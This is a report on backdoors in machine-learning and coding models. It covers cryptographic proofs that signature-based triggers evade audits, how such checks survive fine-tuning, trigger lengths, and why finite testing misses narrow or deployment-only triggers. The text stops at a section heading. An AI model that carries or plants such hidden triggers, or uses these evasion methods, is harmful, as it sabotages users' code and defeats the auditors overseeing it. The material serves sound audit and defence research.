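# Undetectable backdoors and the limits of testing AI models for hidden triggers

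## What a planted backdoor is and what an auditor can examine

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted change that makes the model misbehave on inputs containing a secret trigger and behave normally on all others. The term comes from computer security, where it means a hidden way into a program that somebody has kept for later use. An inspector can read an ordinary program's source code, but a neural network's behavior depends on its weights, often billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell what they do just by reading them. Cryptographers have proved theorems about whether an inspector with enough patience and computing power could still find a backdoor in the weights, and machine-learning researchers have run experiments, with results that seem at first to conflict.

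### A coding model that recognises its customer

Suppose a company publishes a coding model for anyone to download. When a student or a hospital asks it for a login page, it writes good code. When a request appears to come from a defence contractor, it writes a login page that works and passes review but contains a flaw an attacker can use later. The signs that point to a defence contractor are the trigger. The insecure code is the payload, which is what the model produces once triggered. The model's arithmetic must also contain a trigger rule, the test that decides whether an input counts as a trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) calls this rule the verifier and writes it as a function V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 if not.

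The example is plausible. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) reported that code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor, though a gap in averages can have causes other than a planted trigger. The policy report *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) opens with a fictional case set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives corrupt an American coding agent so that it adds subtle bugs when it meets naming styles that only federal contractors use. The bugs, such as edge cases in the logic that checks who is logging in, are rare enough to stay within the normal error rate of machine-written code.

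Banerjee and Aarne also note that contractor-style naming might turn up in the AI company's own tests and set off the backdoor there. Their fictional operatives could instead choose a passphrase, such as an odd variable name, and have insiders at the target firms slip it into files. The attacker then holds a backdoor key, the secret that lets its holder make triggers. With contractor-style naming there is hardly a key, because any real contractor sets off the backdoor just by asking for code.

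The theoretical literature is mostly about backdoors that use a secret key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces the problem with the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a key that shows how to alter a few bits of any application, perhaps the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The firm can then sell approvals. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications as often as it likes without noticing the backdoor, because almost no honest application happens to contain the right digits.

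In language models, the trigger and payload can also be less fixed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the standard backdoor as a fixed trigger tied to a fixed payload. It contrasts this with a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly favours a particular person or organisation across varied situations and by varied means. The coding model falls between the two, because its trigger may be fairly definite but its payload, insecure code, can take the form of many different programs.

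### What the buyer of an open-weight model receives

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Anyone with the necessary computing power can download it and use it as they like (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Developers usually keep back the training data and code, so the common term "open source" is imprecise (Hall, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. By March 2026 other developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the hosting site Hugging Face.

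According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and expects that replacing one could take six months. The two House committees that collected these facts worry about Chinese influence. Their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) argues that a company that adopts a model also brings in the priorities and choices of the people who trained it, and that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. The committees add that others can adapt and rename a downloaded model, so a buyer may not know who originally trained it, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. The government has started to act on such worries. By October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security had told federal civilian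 agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to the Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026).

The risk of a backdoor is separate from the concern that a Chinese model will send its users' data to China. Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University, says the model cannot send data to China if a company runs it on its own infrastructure, the news site KrASIA reported. Running the model this way does not remove a backdoor, however, because the trigger rule is in the weights. The same article quotes Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, who accepts that a backdoor is "theoretically possible" but knows of no documented case.

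An auditor checking a particular model for a backdoor has all of its weights and its architecture, the plan of how the weights combine. The auditor can run the model on private machines as many times as the budget allows, inspect the intermediate numbers it computes on each input, and train it further. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also introduced a scanner for checking open-weight models in bulk.

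The auditor lacks the records of how the model was trained. Without the training data, the auditor cannot search for planted examples, which rules out data auditing, one of the four defences that Banerjee and Aarne recommend. Without the training code and the random seeds (the starting numbers that fix every chance choice during training, such as the initial weights), the auditor cannot repeat the training and compare the results. Saved copies from earlier stages of training would also help, but developers seldom publish a full set. Auditors also have little time if their assessment is to matter to buyers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), finished assessing GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, 22 days after its release.

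Auditors also differ in how much they already suspect, which Lamerton and Roger grade in five levels. At the first level, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, the auditor knows that secret loyalties exist. Auditors at the third level know the condition that activates the behaviour, those at the fourth know whom it benefits, and those at the fifth know both and only need to confirm them. Someone examining a coding model from a rival state can make a fair guess about who would benefit, but that guess does not reveal which words in a prompt would activate the behaviour.

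### Access, routes and tasks

What an auditor can find depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, like a customer who pays to use a model over the internet. With white-box access, the auditor also has the architecture and all the weights. This report follows Goldwasser and colleagues in using these terms for the auditor's access, though elsewhere in the security literature they often describe how much an attacker knows.

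Open weights give an auditor white-box access, but the white-box auditors in the theoretical papers have more than the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues let the auditor see the training data, and Kaneko assumes that the whole training procedure is public except for the trigger rule. If these auditors cannot find a backdoor, neither can an auditor who has only the weights. But a method that repeats the developer's training may need materials that the buyer of a foreign model will never get.

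Backdoors also differ in their installation route, the way the trigger rule gets into the model. Poisoning installs the rule only through the examples and labels the model learns from. In the running case, the training set would contain contractors' requests answered with flawed code, and the model would learn the rule through ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the model's errors. A second route is to run an unmodified algorithm on clean data but draw the supposedly random numbers used in training from a rigged source. The developer can also write the rule directly into the weights instead of training it in. Kaneko lists further channels, including an outside server that the model queries while it runs, but a self-contained model on the buyer's own machine doesn't use one.

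Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoning the main danger. They rank direct changes to the weights lower, partly because a developer can detect crude tampering by comparing the model with saved earlier copies. But the attacker they consider most likely is a foreign state working against the company that trains the model. Such a state has to plant text in public code repositories and hope that it survives the company's filters, or break in, or recruit someone inside. They also warn about insiders, above all executives, who can often override their own company's security controls. A developer acting under state direction has at least as much freedom as such an executive. It doesn't have to get text past another company's filters, and it keeps the saved copies itself, so all three routes are open to it.

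"Finding a backdoor" can mean any of three tasks. Detection is determining that a backdoor exists. Reconstruction is recovering the trigger rule, which lets an auditor tell whether any new input would set off the backdoor. Elicitation is making the backdoor fire once. Success at one task does not guarantee success at another. An auditor might notice a statistical oddity in the coding model's weights and conclude that someone has tampered with it, without seeing any bad code. A tester might happen on one prompt that produces a flawed login page and still not know whether the model reacted to the contractor's name or to something else in the request. Kaneko states that the proofs in his paper concern only reconstruction.

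Even when a tester triggers the coding model's backdoor, the result is harder to recognise than the formal definitions suggest. Kaneko assumes a quick, reliable check of whether the backdoor has fired. In his experiments the payload is a fixed sentence, so the check is a simple comparison of strings. Insecure code has no comparable check. Models without a backdoor also write insecure code, so a tester who triggers the backdoor once may file the result as an ordinary bug. The same prompt also gives different programs on different runs, which is why *What's in America's Code?*, a study of coding models by the American consultancy Booz Allen, repeated its key tests up to 15 times.

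### The cryptography behind the proofs

The strongest claims about hidden backdoors rely on methods from cryptography for proving that something is hard to find. These proofs assume that the searcher has limited computing time. "Undetectable" in this literature means undetectable by any efficient algorithm, so an auditor with unlimited time could often succeed. An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. Trying every combination of 100 bits takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

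A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The textbook candidate is multiplying prime numbers. Anyone can work out that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but someone given only 8,633 has to search for the factors. The search is short for numbers this small. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them still takes only a moment, and much of the encryption in use relies on the belief that finding the factors is infeasible.

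Digital signatures build on one-way functions. A phone maker holds a secret signing key and puts the matching public verification key in every phone. The maker signs each software update, and the phone checks the signature before installing it. Anyone can take the phone apart and read the verification key, but that does not help them sign an update of their own. In the standard definition, which Goldwasser and colleagues use, a forger fails even after obtaining signatures on many messages they chose. The corresponding property for a backdoor is non-replicability, which means that seeing some triggers does not help anyone without the key make new ones. If a trigger rule consisted of a signature check, reconstruction would not make elicitation possible. An auditor could read the full rule and recognise every trigger, but still be unable to produce one.

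Computational indistinguishability makes precise the idea that two things look the same. Take a list of a million fair coin flips, and another list of a million bits that a good generator has stretched out of a secret seed of 256 bits. The lists differ in principle, because the generator can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, and someone who tried every seed would find the one behind the second list. No efficient test should be able to tell them apart. For models, the comparison is between those that honest training would produce and those that a backdooring procedure produces. Let A be any efficient algorithm that examines a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored". The two kinds are indistinguishable if

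|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1]|

is negligible, which means that as n grows it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. Such an auditor might as well toss a coin. The definition makes sense only relative to a clean reference, the set of honest models from which the backdoored one is supposed to be indistinguishable, and much turns on which set the proof uses.

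These results assume that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. The argument is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could do one task could also do a second task that we believe nobody can do. For example, suppose someone had a quick way to compute (p − 1)(q − 1) from N = 8,633, where p and q are the prime factors of N, without first finding p and q. They would get 8,448, and could then work out that p + q = 8,633 − 8,448 + 1 = 186. Two numbers with a known sum and a known product are the roots of a quadratic equation, and here the roots are 89 and 97. A quick way to compute (p − 1)(q − 1) would therefore give a quick way to factor N, so if factoring large numbers is hard, computing (p − 1)(q − 1) for them must be hard too.

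Proofs that a backdoor is undetectable show that any efficient detector could be used to solve a problem cryptographers believe to be hard. Some assume only that one-way functions exist. Others assume that a particular problem is hard, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. Unlike an experiment, such a proof covers every efficient detector, including those not yet invented. However, it applies only to models built the way the proof describes.

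Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that no audit can clear a model from an untrusted trainer, and that its users must assume the risk of a backdoor. Kaneko replies that backdoors trained in by poisoning have no cryptographic protection, because if a model can learn a rule from labelled examples, so can a defender. Others hold that defence should not depend on judging the model, and look for ways to neutralise a backdoor or contain its effects without knowing whether it is there.

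## The case that no set of queries can reveal a backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that no efficient series of test queries will reveal, provided that one-way functions exist. If the bank's loan model had such a backdoor, the bank could run past applications and strange invented ones through it and still not find the backdoor. They also prove that a trainer can hide a backdoor in some simple models built from random features, even from an auditor who reads the weights. They therefore warn that the risk "must be assumed" with any untrusted trainer. In the Institute for Advanced Study's article *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022), Or Zamir, one of the four authors, called it "inherently dangerous" to let somebody else train a network and then use it as received.

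### The formal definition

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor takes the place of honest training. It draws samples from a data distribution D, takes a security parameter n that sets how hard the cryptography is to break, and returns a model g together with a backdoor key bk:

(g, bk) ← Backdoor(D, n)

Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a trigger x′ that is close to x but gets the opposite answer:

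‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and g(x′) = −g(x)

Here the answers are +1 (approve) and −1 (reject), and γ is the largest change allowed. In the bank's case, x is an application that would fail and x′ is the same application with a few digits altered. A second version of the definition covers models that return a score between −1 and 1, which the key holder can push to either end of that range.

A clean model h is one that Train, the procedure the client expects the trainer to follow, would produce. The backdoor is black-box undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the backdoored model g and h are computationally indistinguishable to any efficient auditor who can only send queries. The auditor gets one model, with no clean copy for comparison, and has to judge whether it is backdoored. The queries need not be realistic, and the auditor can choose each one after seeing the answers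 to earlier ones.

The backdoored model must therefore be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because an auditor could detect a noticeably worse model by measuring accuracy. For the same reason, triggers must be extremely rare in ordinary data.

### From a checksum to a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simpler backdoor that uses no cryptography. The attacker divides the numbers that make up an input into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits, one for each group. An input passes the trigger check if the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, as specified by that group's secret bit. A given input passes by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and they have an n of around 2,048 in mind. Someone who knows the secret can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. The check runs alongside the original network, and a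 switch at the end selects the output. If the check fails, the switch outputs the original network's answer unchanged.

This backdoor would survive ordinary testing, but its secret is fragile. Anyone who reads the network, or collects enough triggers, can work out how to make more. The authors therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature. They split the input into three parts, x = (w, y, σ), where w is the main content, y is a single bit and σ is a space long enough for an n-bit signature. The backdoored model contains the public verification key vk and works as follows:

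g(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The signature check is now the trigger rule, and the secret signing key is the backdoor key. To get a loan approved, the key holder sets y to 0, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the application.

The attacker adds the check after training, so they need neither the training data nor any control over training. A company could download an open-weight model without a backdoor, add the check and publish the result under a new name. Kaneko's theorem about poisoning does not apply to this construction because the attacker changes the model directly.

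### Why a successful audit would be a forgery

The models g and h give the same answer on every input that lacks a valid signature. If an auditor without the signing key finds even one input on which they differ, that input contains a message and a valid signature for it. The auditor has then forged a signature, which the signature scheme is supposed to make infeasible.

The proof also has to deal with auditors who never catch a difference outright but build up statistical evidence over many queries. Take any efficient auditor A and imagine running it twice with the same random choices, once against h and once against the g built from that h. The first query is the same in both runs, because A has learned nothing yet. Unless it carries a valid signature, both models answer it identically, so the second query is the same too, and so on. The two runs can diverge only after A submits a validly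 signed input, which gives

|Pr[A outputs 1 on g] − Pr[A outputs 1 on h]| ≤ Pr[A submits a validly signed input while querying h].

Anyone could then use A to forge signatures. The forger, given only the verification key, trains an honest model h and lets A audit it. Before answering each query, the forger runs Verify on it, and stops as soon as one passes. This takes polynomial time. If A had more than a negligible chance of telling g from h, the forger would have more than a negligible chance of breaking the signature scheme.

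Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help the auditor, because until a query contains a valid signature, every answer is one that the honest model would have given. If the coding model's trigger rule were a signature check, an auditor could vary the customer's name across a million prompts and learn nothing about the rule from the replies.

The argument still works if the auditor reads the whole model, including vk, since the forger has vk and can give it to the auditor. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even with white-box access, nobody without the signing key can efficiently find an input on which the two models differ.

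The theorem's only assumption, that one-way functions exist, is hard to dispute. All cryptographic protocols rely on these functions, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains, so the guarantee holds as long as any kind of cryptography is possible.

The result also undermines tests of robustness, which check whether small changes to an input can flip the model's answer. Suppose a training method produced only robust classifiers. A dishonest trainer could still deliver a model in which a small change to any input triggers the backdoor, and no amount of querying would distinguish it from a robust one.

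### Why captured triggers do not help

Suppose the bank's investigators catch a thousand customers who bought approvals, and obtain each application before and after the change. If the backdoor is non-replicable, these examples do not help them make a new example. The formal definition compares two people who both hold the backdoored model. Only one of them can also ask the key holder to turn inputs of their choice into triggers, as many times as an efficient algorithm allows. The backdoor is non-replicable if that person's chance of producing a new pair of nearby inputs with different answers is at most negligibly higher than the other's.

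The definition has to be comparative because classifiers without backdoors also have weaknesses. Researchers can often flip such a classifier's answer by making small changes to an input. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and a signature check does not remove them.

The proof again relies on signatures being hard to forge. If an investigator produced a new input that passed the check, it would contain a message and signature that the key holder never supplied. This must count as a forgery even when the message is old and only the signature is new, so the proof requires "strong" unforgeability, which rules out fresh signatures on messages already signed. The investigator might instead find an ordinary adversarial example, but someone without any captured triggers could have found it the same way, by generating a new pair of keys, putting the new verification key into the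 model and making triggers with the new signing key.

This guarantee relies on the signature covering all the rest of the input. That works for a loan application, which the customer fills in before the key holder signs it. But a coding assistant's prompt may combine the user's request with instructions and files from several places, and an attacker who plants one file cannot know what the rest will be, so cannot sign it. If the signature covered only the planted passage, anyone who saw the passage could trigger the backdoor by pasting it into another prompt.

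### Whether further training removes the check

Companies often train a downloaded model further on their own data, but Goldwasser and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this disrupts a hidden backdoor. Ordinary training data contains no valid signatures, so the backdoor's signature check always returns "no". If the check ends in a unit whose output stays flat at zero for all such inputs, slightly changing the weights inside the check has no effect on the model's answers. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect of a small change, so it leaves these weights unchanged. The researchers expect most natural ways of building the check to behave this way.

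They then prove, more generally, that any network of depth d can be turned into one of depth d + 1 that computes the same function, is larger by only a constant factor, and is persistent for every loss function. A network is persistent for a loss function ℓ (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) if ∇ℓ(w) = 0 at its current weights w, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. The construction runs three copies of the network and takes a majority vote. Changing a single weight can spoil at most one copy, and the other two outvote it, so every component of the gradient is zero.

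The proof uses networks of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, so a vote can correct an error completely. A language model outputs probabilities that shift a little with almost every weight. The argument also applies only to losses that depend on the weights only through the network's outputs. Many training recipes add weight decay, which would still change the weights because it shrinks them all slightly at each step. The bigger problem for an attacker is that the construction freezes the whole model, so a company that trained it on thousands of its own files would see no improvement and know that something was wrong. The flat check is the more worrying possibility because it leaves the rest of the model free to learn.

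### How long the trigger has to be

A trigger of this kind has to contain a whole signature. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, produces 512-bit signatures. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. If the list has 131,072 (2¹⁷) entries, each token can carry at most 17 bits, so the signature takes up about 30 tokens (512 ÷ 17), which look like random fragments. Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, has 2,420-byte signatures, which would need about 1,140 tokens.

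No defence contractor will type 30 particular random tokens by accident. Contractors also don't have the signing key, so the coding model that recognises them by how they write cannot rely on a signature check alone. To set off a trigger that checks for a signature, the attacker must control part of the input and put signed text there.

### A working version for image classifiers

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) implemented the construction for image recognition in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*. They hid a message and its signature in the lowest-order bits of certain pixels, where the eye can't see the change, and ran a signature checker beside an ordinary network, ResNet-18. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and on the larger photographs of ImageNet.

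| Test images | Clean model | Backdoored model, signature misplaced | Backdoored model, valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.29% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

The percentages are shares of marked images that each model classified correctly. A single misplaced pixel stopped the backdoor from activating. The "boon" in the paper's subtitle, "Boon and Bane", is that an honest developer can use the same kind of check to prove ownership of a stolen model.

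The experiment confirms that the construction works as designed, but it also exposes a gap between the formal definition and a real audit. The definition considers only the model's answers, while an auditor can also measure how long they take, and reading the hidden message slows the model down. With Dilithium2 signatures on ImageNet, a triggered run took up to 25.8 times longer than a run of the clean ResNet-18, though the relative slowdown was smaller for larger networks. Ordinary images should be slow too, because the model has to check every image for a signature.

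Ngo and colleagues also sign less than the theorem requires. The message they sign contains a text chosen by the attacker and the image's correct label, but not the image itself. Someone who captured one triggered image could apparently copy its marked bits into another image and trigger the backdoor again, so this version seems to lose non-replicability.

### Inputs that are not bits

The proof treats inputs as strings of zeros and ones, but a neural network can compute with any real numbers. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk on joint work with three colleagues, the cryptographer Adi Shamir calls the result "technically correct" but objects that a secure signature check may stop being secure once someone builds it as a network and gives it fractions as inputs.

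His simplest example is a network that hides a secret string of n bits and outputs a positive number only when the input matches it. For the secret 101, the formula max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) does this. Someone who can submit only zeros and ones learns from a wrong guess only that it was wrong, and may need about 2ⁿ guesses. If real numbers are allowed, they can start from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and raise one coordinate at a time by n, here 3. Raising x₁ to 3.5 makes the output 2.5, so the first bit is 1. Raising x₂ instead makes the output 0, so the second bit is 0. This method finds the whole secret in n queries.

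The published version, *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026), reports that an attack of this type on AES, a standard encryption method, recovered the key every time. It also describes extra layers that restore security and add little to the size of the network. Shamir notes that such layers can also protect a signature check. However, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* that the protection holds for exact real numbers but not for the rounded numbers that computers use. They broke the protected version of AES with 128 queries, then blocked the attack with a small repair. It is still an open question whether the whole construction can be proved secure in rounded arithmetic.

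This objection matters little for a language model behind an ordinary text interface, because a customer can send only whole tokens. It matters more for an auditor who has the weights and can feed arbitrary numbers into the first layer. Whether this auditor can trigger the backdoor depends on how carefully the attacker built the check.

### What the authors concede

Goldwasser and colleagues call black-box undetectability "a relatively weak guarantee". They do not try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the model's internals, and they accept that such a person may be able to detect it. Michael Kim, a co-author, told Quanta Magazine that the check might just be a piece of Python code attached to the network. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that white-box undetectability is a strictly stronger guarantee.

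"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also explores ways to make the check less conspicuous. It shows that some lattice-based signature schemes fit into a network only four layers deep, so the check adds no depth to a model that already has four or more layers. The result looks more like something training might have produced, but the paper does not manage to prove that it would fool anyone. The paper also considers obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can understand how it works, but finds the standard guarantee too weak for this purpose. It leaves open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

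If a bank can only query its model, the black-box theorem therefore fully supports the warning that the risk "must be assumed". A buyer of open weights can look for the check, so the warning applies to that buyer only if the attacker can hide the check.

The definitions also concern models that return a single label or score, whereas a language model writes long passages with some randomness. The forgery argument should still hold, since it requires only that the two models behave identically on unsigned inputs, and other researchers have since built cryptographic backdoors into language models. The payload is harder to carry over to language models. The backdoored classifier only has to return a fixed value to approve a loan, but the coding model needs a second skill, stored somewhere in its weights, to write a login page that works, passes review and contains a usable flaw. An auditor might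 find that skill without forging a signature.

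## The case that finite testing misses narrow triggers

A backdoor can survive testing even without cryptography. If its trigger is rare enough among the inputs a tester might try, the tester will probably never find it, and the chance of missing it is easy to calculate. This argument applies even to crude backdoors, such as a fixed passphrase, and needs no unproved assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. But the result depends heavily on how the tester picks inputs, and the strongest objection to the argument is based on this dependence.

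### What a clean record rules out

The trigger rate, p, is the share of inputs from a stated population that set the backdoor off. Suppose a tester picks n inputs from that population independently and at random. Each misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

where the approximation holds for small p. Say one coding request in a million sets off the backdoor, and the tester runs a million requests. The chance of missing it every time is about 37%. Three million requests would bring it down to 5%.

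A tester can use the same formula to put an upper bound on the trigger rate after n clean tests. Testers usually rule out any rate that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. A million clean tests therefore put a 95% upper bound of about three in a million on the trigger rate. A model that handles a billion requests a day could still misbehave about 3,000 times a day within that bound.

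These figures overstate the chance of detection because they assume that every test containing the trigger reveals the backdoor. Suppose the coding model writes flawed code in only half of the triggered runs, and reviewers notice one flaw in ten. Each test then has a p/20 chance of revealing the backdoor, and the chance that a million tests reveal nothing rises from 37% to 95%. The figures also assume that the tests are independent. A million light rewordings of the same hundred requests provide much less evidence than a million separate requests.

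The bound also applies only to the population the tester sampled. The LessWrong essay *Where did D go* describes a hypothetical attacker who knows that deployed systems receive sensor readings to four significant figures, while the test platforms supply only three. A trigger that needs the fourth figure would never fire in testing, however long the testing lasts, but could fire constantly in use.

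### A passphrase of five tokens

If an attacker has insiders at the target firms who can slip an odd variable name into a file, the attacker can make the trigger rate almost as low as they like. Without insiders, the attacker needs a trigger that real users will supply themselves, which forces the rate up. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ such sequences, so a tester who tried 10¹⁸ of them would have a one-in-ten-million chance of finding the right one.

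Testing many passphrases in one long prompt reduces the computation needed by at most a factor of five. If the backdoor reacts to the passphrase anywhere in the text, a prompt of a million tokens tests almost a million passphrases, because a new run of five tokens starts at nearly every token. The number of prompts needed falls from 10²⁵ to about 10¹⁹, but the model still has to read about one token per passphrase, compared with five when each is tested separately. The shortest text that contains every possible run has 10²⁵ + 4 tokens, and a tester who processed a billion tokens a second would need about 317 million years to get through it.

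Faster hardware doesn't help much either. A thousandfold speed-up cuts the search time to 317,000 years, and the attacker can more than cancel that gain by adding a sixth token, which multiplies the number of possible triggers by 100,000.

The attacker has to choose the passphrase at random. If it consists of five words from a list of 2,000 common programming terms, there are only 3.2 × 10¹⁶ possibilities, and the same tester could try them all in about a year, counting each word as one token. A passphrase is also weaker than a digital signature because anyone who sees it once can reuse it.

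### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers ran into the limits of testing decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to show that a program was reliable enough. They treated the program as a black box that fails on each input with a constant probability p. The chance that it fails at least once in n inputs is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that n tests miss a trigger is (1 − p)ⁿ.

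A system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight fails on average about once every ten billion hours. Testers would have to wait more than a million years for a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli also considered a common shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. They fitted such a curve to data on six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if the curve stayed accurate down to the permitted failure rate, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

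Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. A program that gets one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing. Flight software doesn't qualify because it receives ten or more inputs a second. A language model comes closer because a tester can run many copies at once. At 1,000 requests a second, it would take 35 days to run the three billion clean tests needed to bound the trigger rate at one in a billion. Someone would then have to judge three billion pieces of code, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking the answers often makes a test slower than real use.

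Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has even odds of running for another thousand. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion such hours, unless they have other grounds for confidence. By the same reasoning, a model that passes a million test prompts has about a one in a thousand chance of handling the next billion without failure.

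This calculation leaves out the possibility that the failure rate is exactly zero, which matters for backdoors because most models presumably have none. Suppose the tester thinks at the start that there is a probability s that the model contains a backdoor with trigger rate p. After n clean tests, Bayes' rule gives

s(1 − p)ⁿ / [s(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − s]

Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden trigger. If the trigger would appear in one in a million test inputs, a million clean tests lower that probability to about 4%. If the trigger is a random five-token passphrase, the same tests leave it at 10%, to many decimal places. Confidence that the model has no such passphrase has to come from other evidence, such as who trained the model and how.

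Littlewood and Strigini also explain why testing software under more extreme conditions doesn't solve the problem. If a bridge holds far more weight than it will ever carry, engineers can infer that it is safe under lighter loads. But software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so handling one input correctly is little evidence that it will handle similar inputs correctly. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Those faults were accidental, but someone who plants a backdoor can deliberately choose a rare combination as the trigger.

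### Testing combinations on purpose

A combination that is rare in ordinary use may be easy to produce deliberately. Suppose the coding model misbehaves only when the customer is a defence contractor, the task involves logging in and the date is after January 2028. If each condition holds independently for one request in a thousand, all three occur together in one ordinary request in a billion. But a tester who has listed all three conditions can toss a coin to decide whether to include each one, which produces the trigger in one test in eight on average.

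The tester need not know which conditions matter. Suppose the list has 100 yes/no attributes, covering such things as the customer, the programming language and the date. Trying every setting would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests, but the tester only needs a set of tests in which every combination of three attributes turns up somewhere. There are 161,700 ways to pick three attributes out of 100, and each trio has eight possible settings, which makes 1,293,600 combinations. A random test contains any given one with probability 1/8, so N random tests all miss it with probability (7/8)ᴺ. The chance of missing at least one of the 1,293,600 is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

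1,293,600 × (7/8)ᴺ

This falls below 5% at N = 128. So 128 random settings cover every three-way combination with at least 95% probability, and a carefully constructed set can be smaller still. A longer list costs little extra. With 1,000 attributes, the same calculation gives 180 tests. Triggers that combine more attributes are much more expensive to cover:

| Attributes in the trigger, out of 100 listed | Random tests for 95% coverage |
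|---|---|
| 3 | 128 |
| 5 | 775 |
| 10 | about 41,000 |
| 20 | about 68 million |

The counting argument is much weaker for triggers of this type. It depends on the trigger being rare in the population of inputs the tester samples from, and here the tester has built a population in which it is common.

The method assumes that the payload fires reliably, but a modest number of extra tests can make up for one that doesn't. The method needs 265 tests instead of 128 if the payload fires in half of the triggered runs, and about 1,360 if it fires in a tenth of them.

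Recognising the payload is harder when it is insecure code. Suppose one login page in five has a flaw even without a backdoor. In 128 tests, each three-way combination occurs about 16 times. If each occurred exactly 16 times, around 300 harmless combinations would produce ten or more flawed pages by chance. The tester could rerun every combination that reached ten and see which keep producing flaws, so a strong payload would still be found with moderate extra testing. Detecting a payload that raises the flaw rate only slightly would take many more runs and a careful comparison of flaw rates between prompts.

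The easiest assumption for an attacker to break is that the attributes are on the list. Somebody checking a rival state's coding model would surely list defence contractors, and might list dates and types of task, but nobody can list a random passphrase. Even a listed attribute may fail to match the real trigger, because the tester must express it in a particular way. A prompt that names a defence contractor doesn't test for a backdoor that reacts to the contractor's style of naming variables. And if the backdoor also requires some sign of real use that every artificial prompt lacks, like the fourth significant figure in the sensor example, no combination of the listed attributes will set it off.

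### Estimating events that no test has produced

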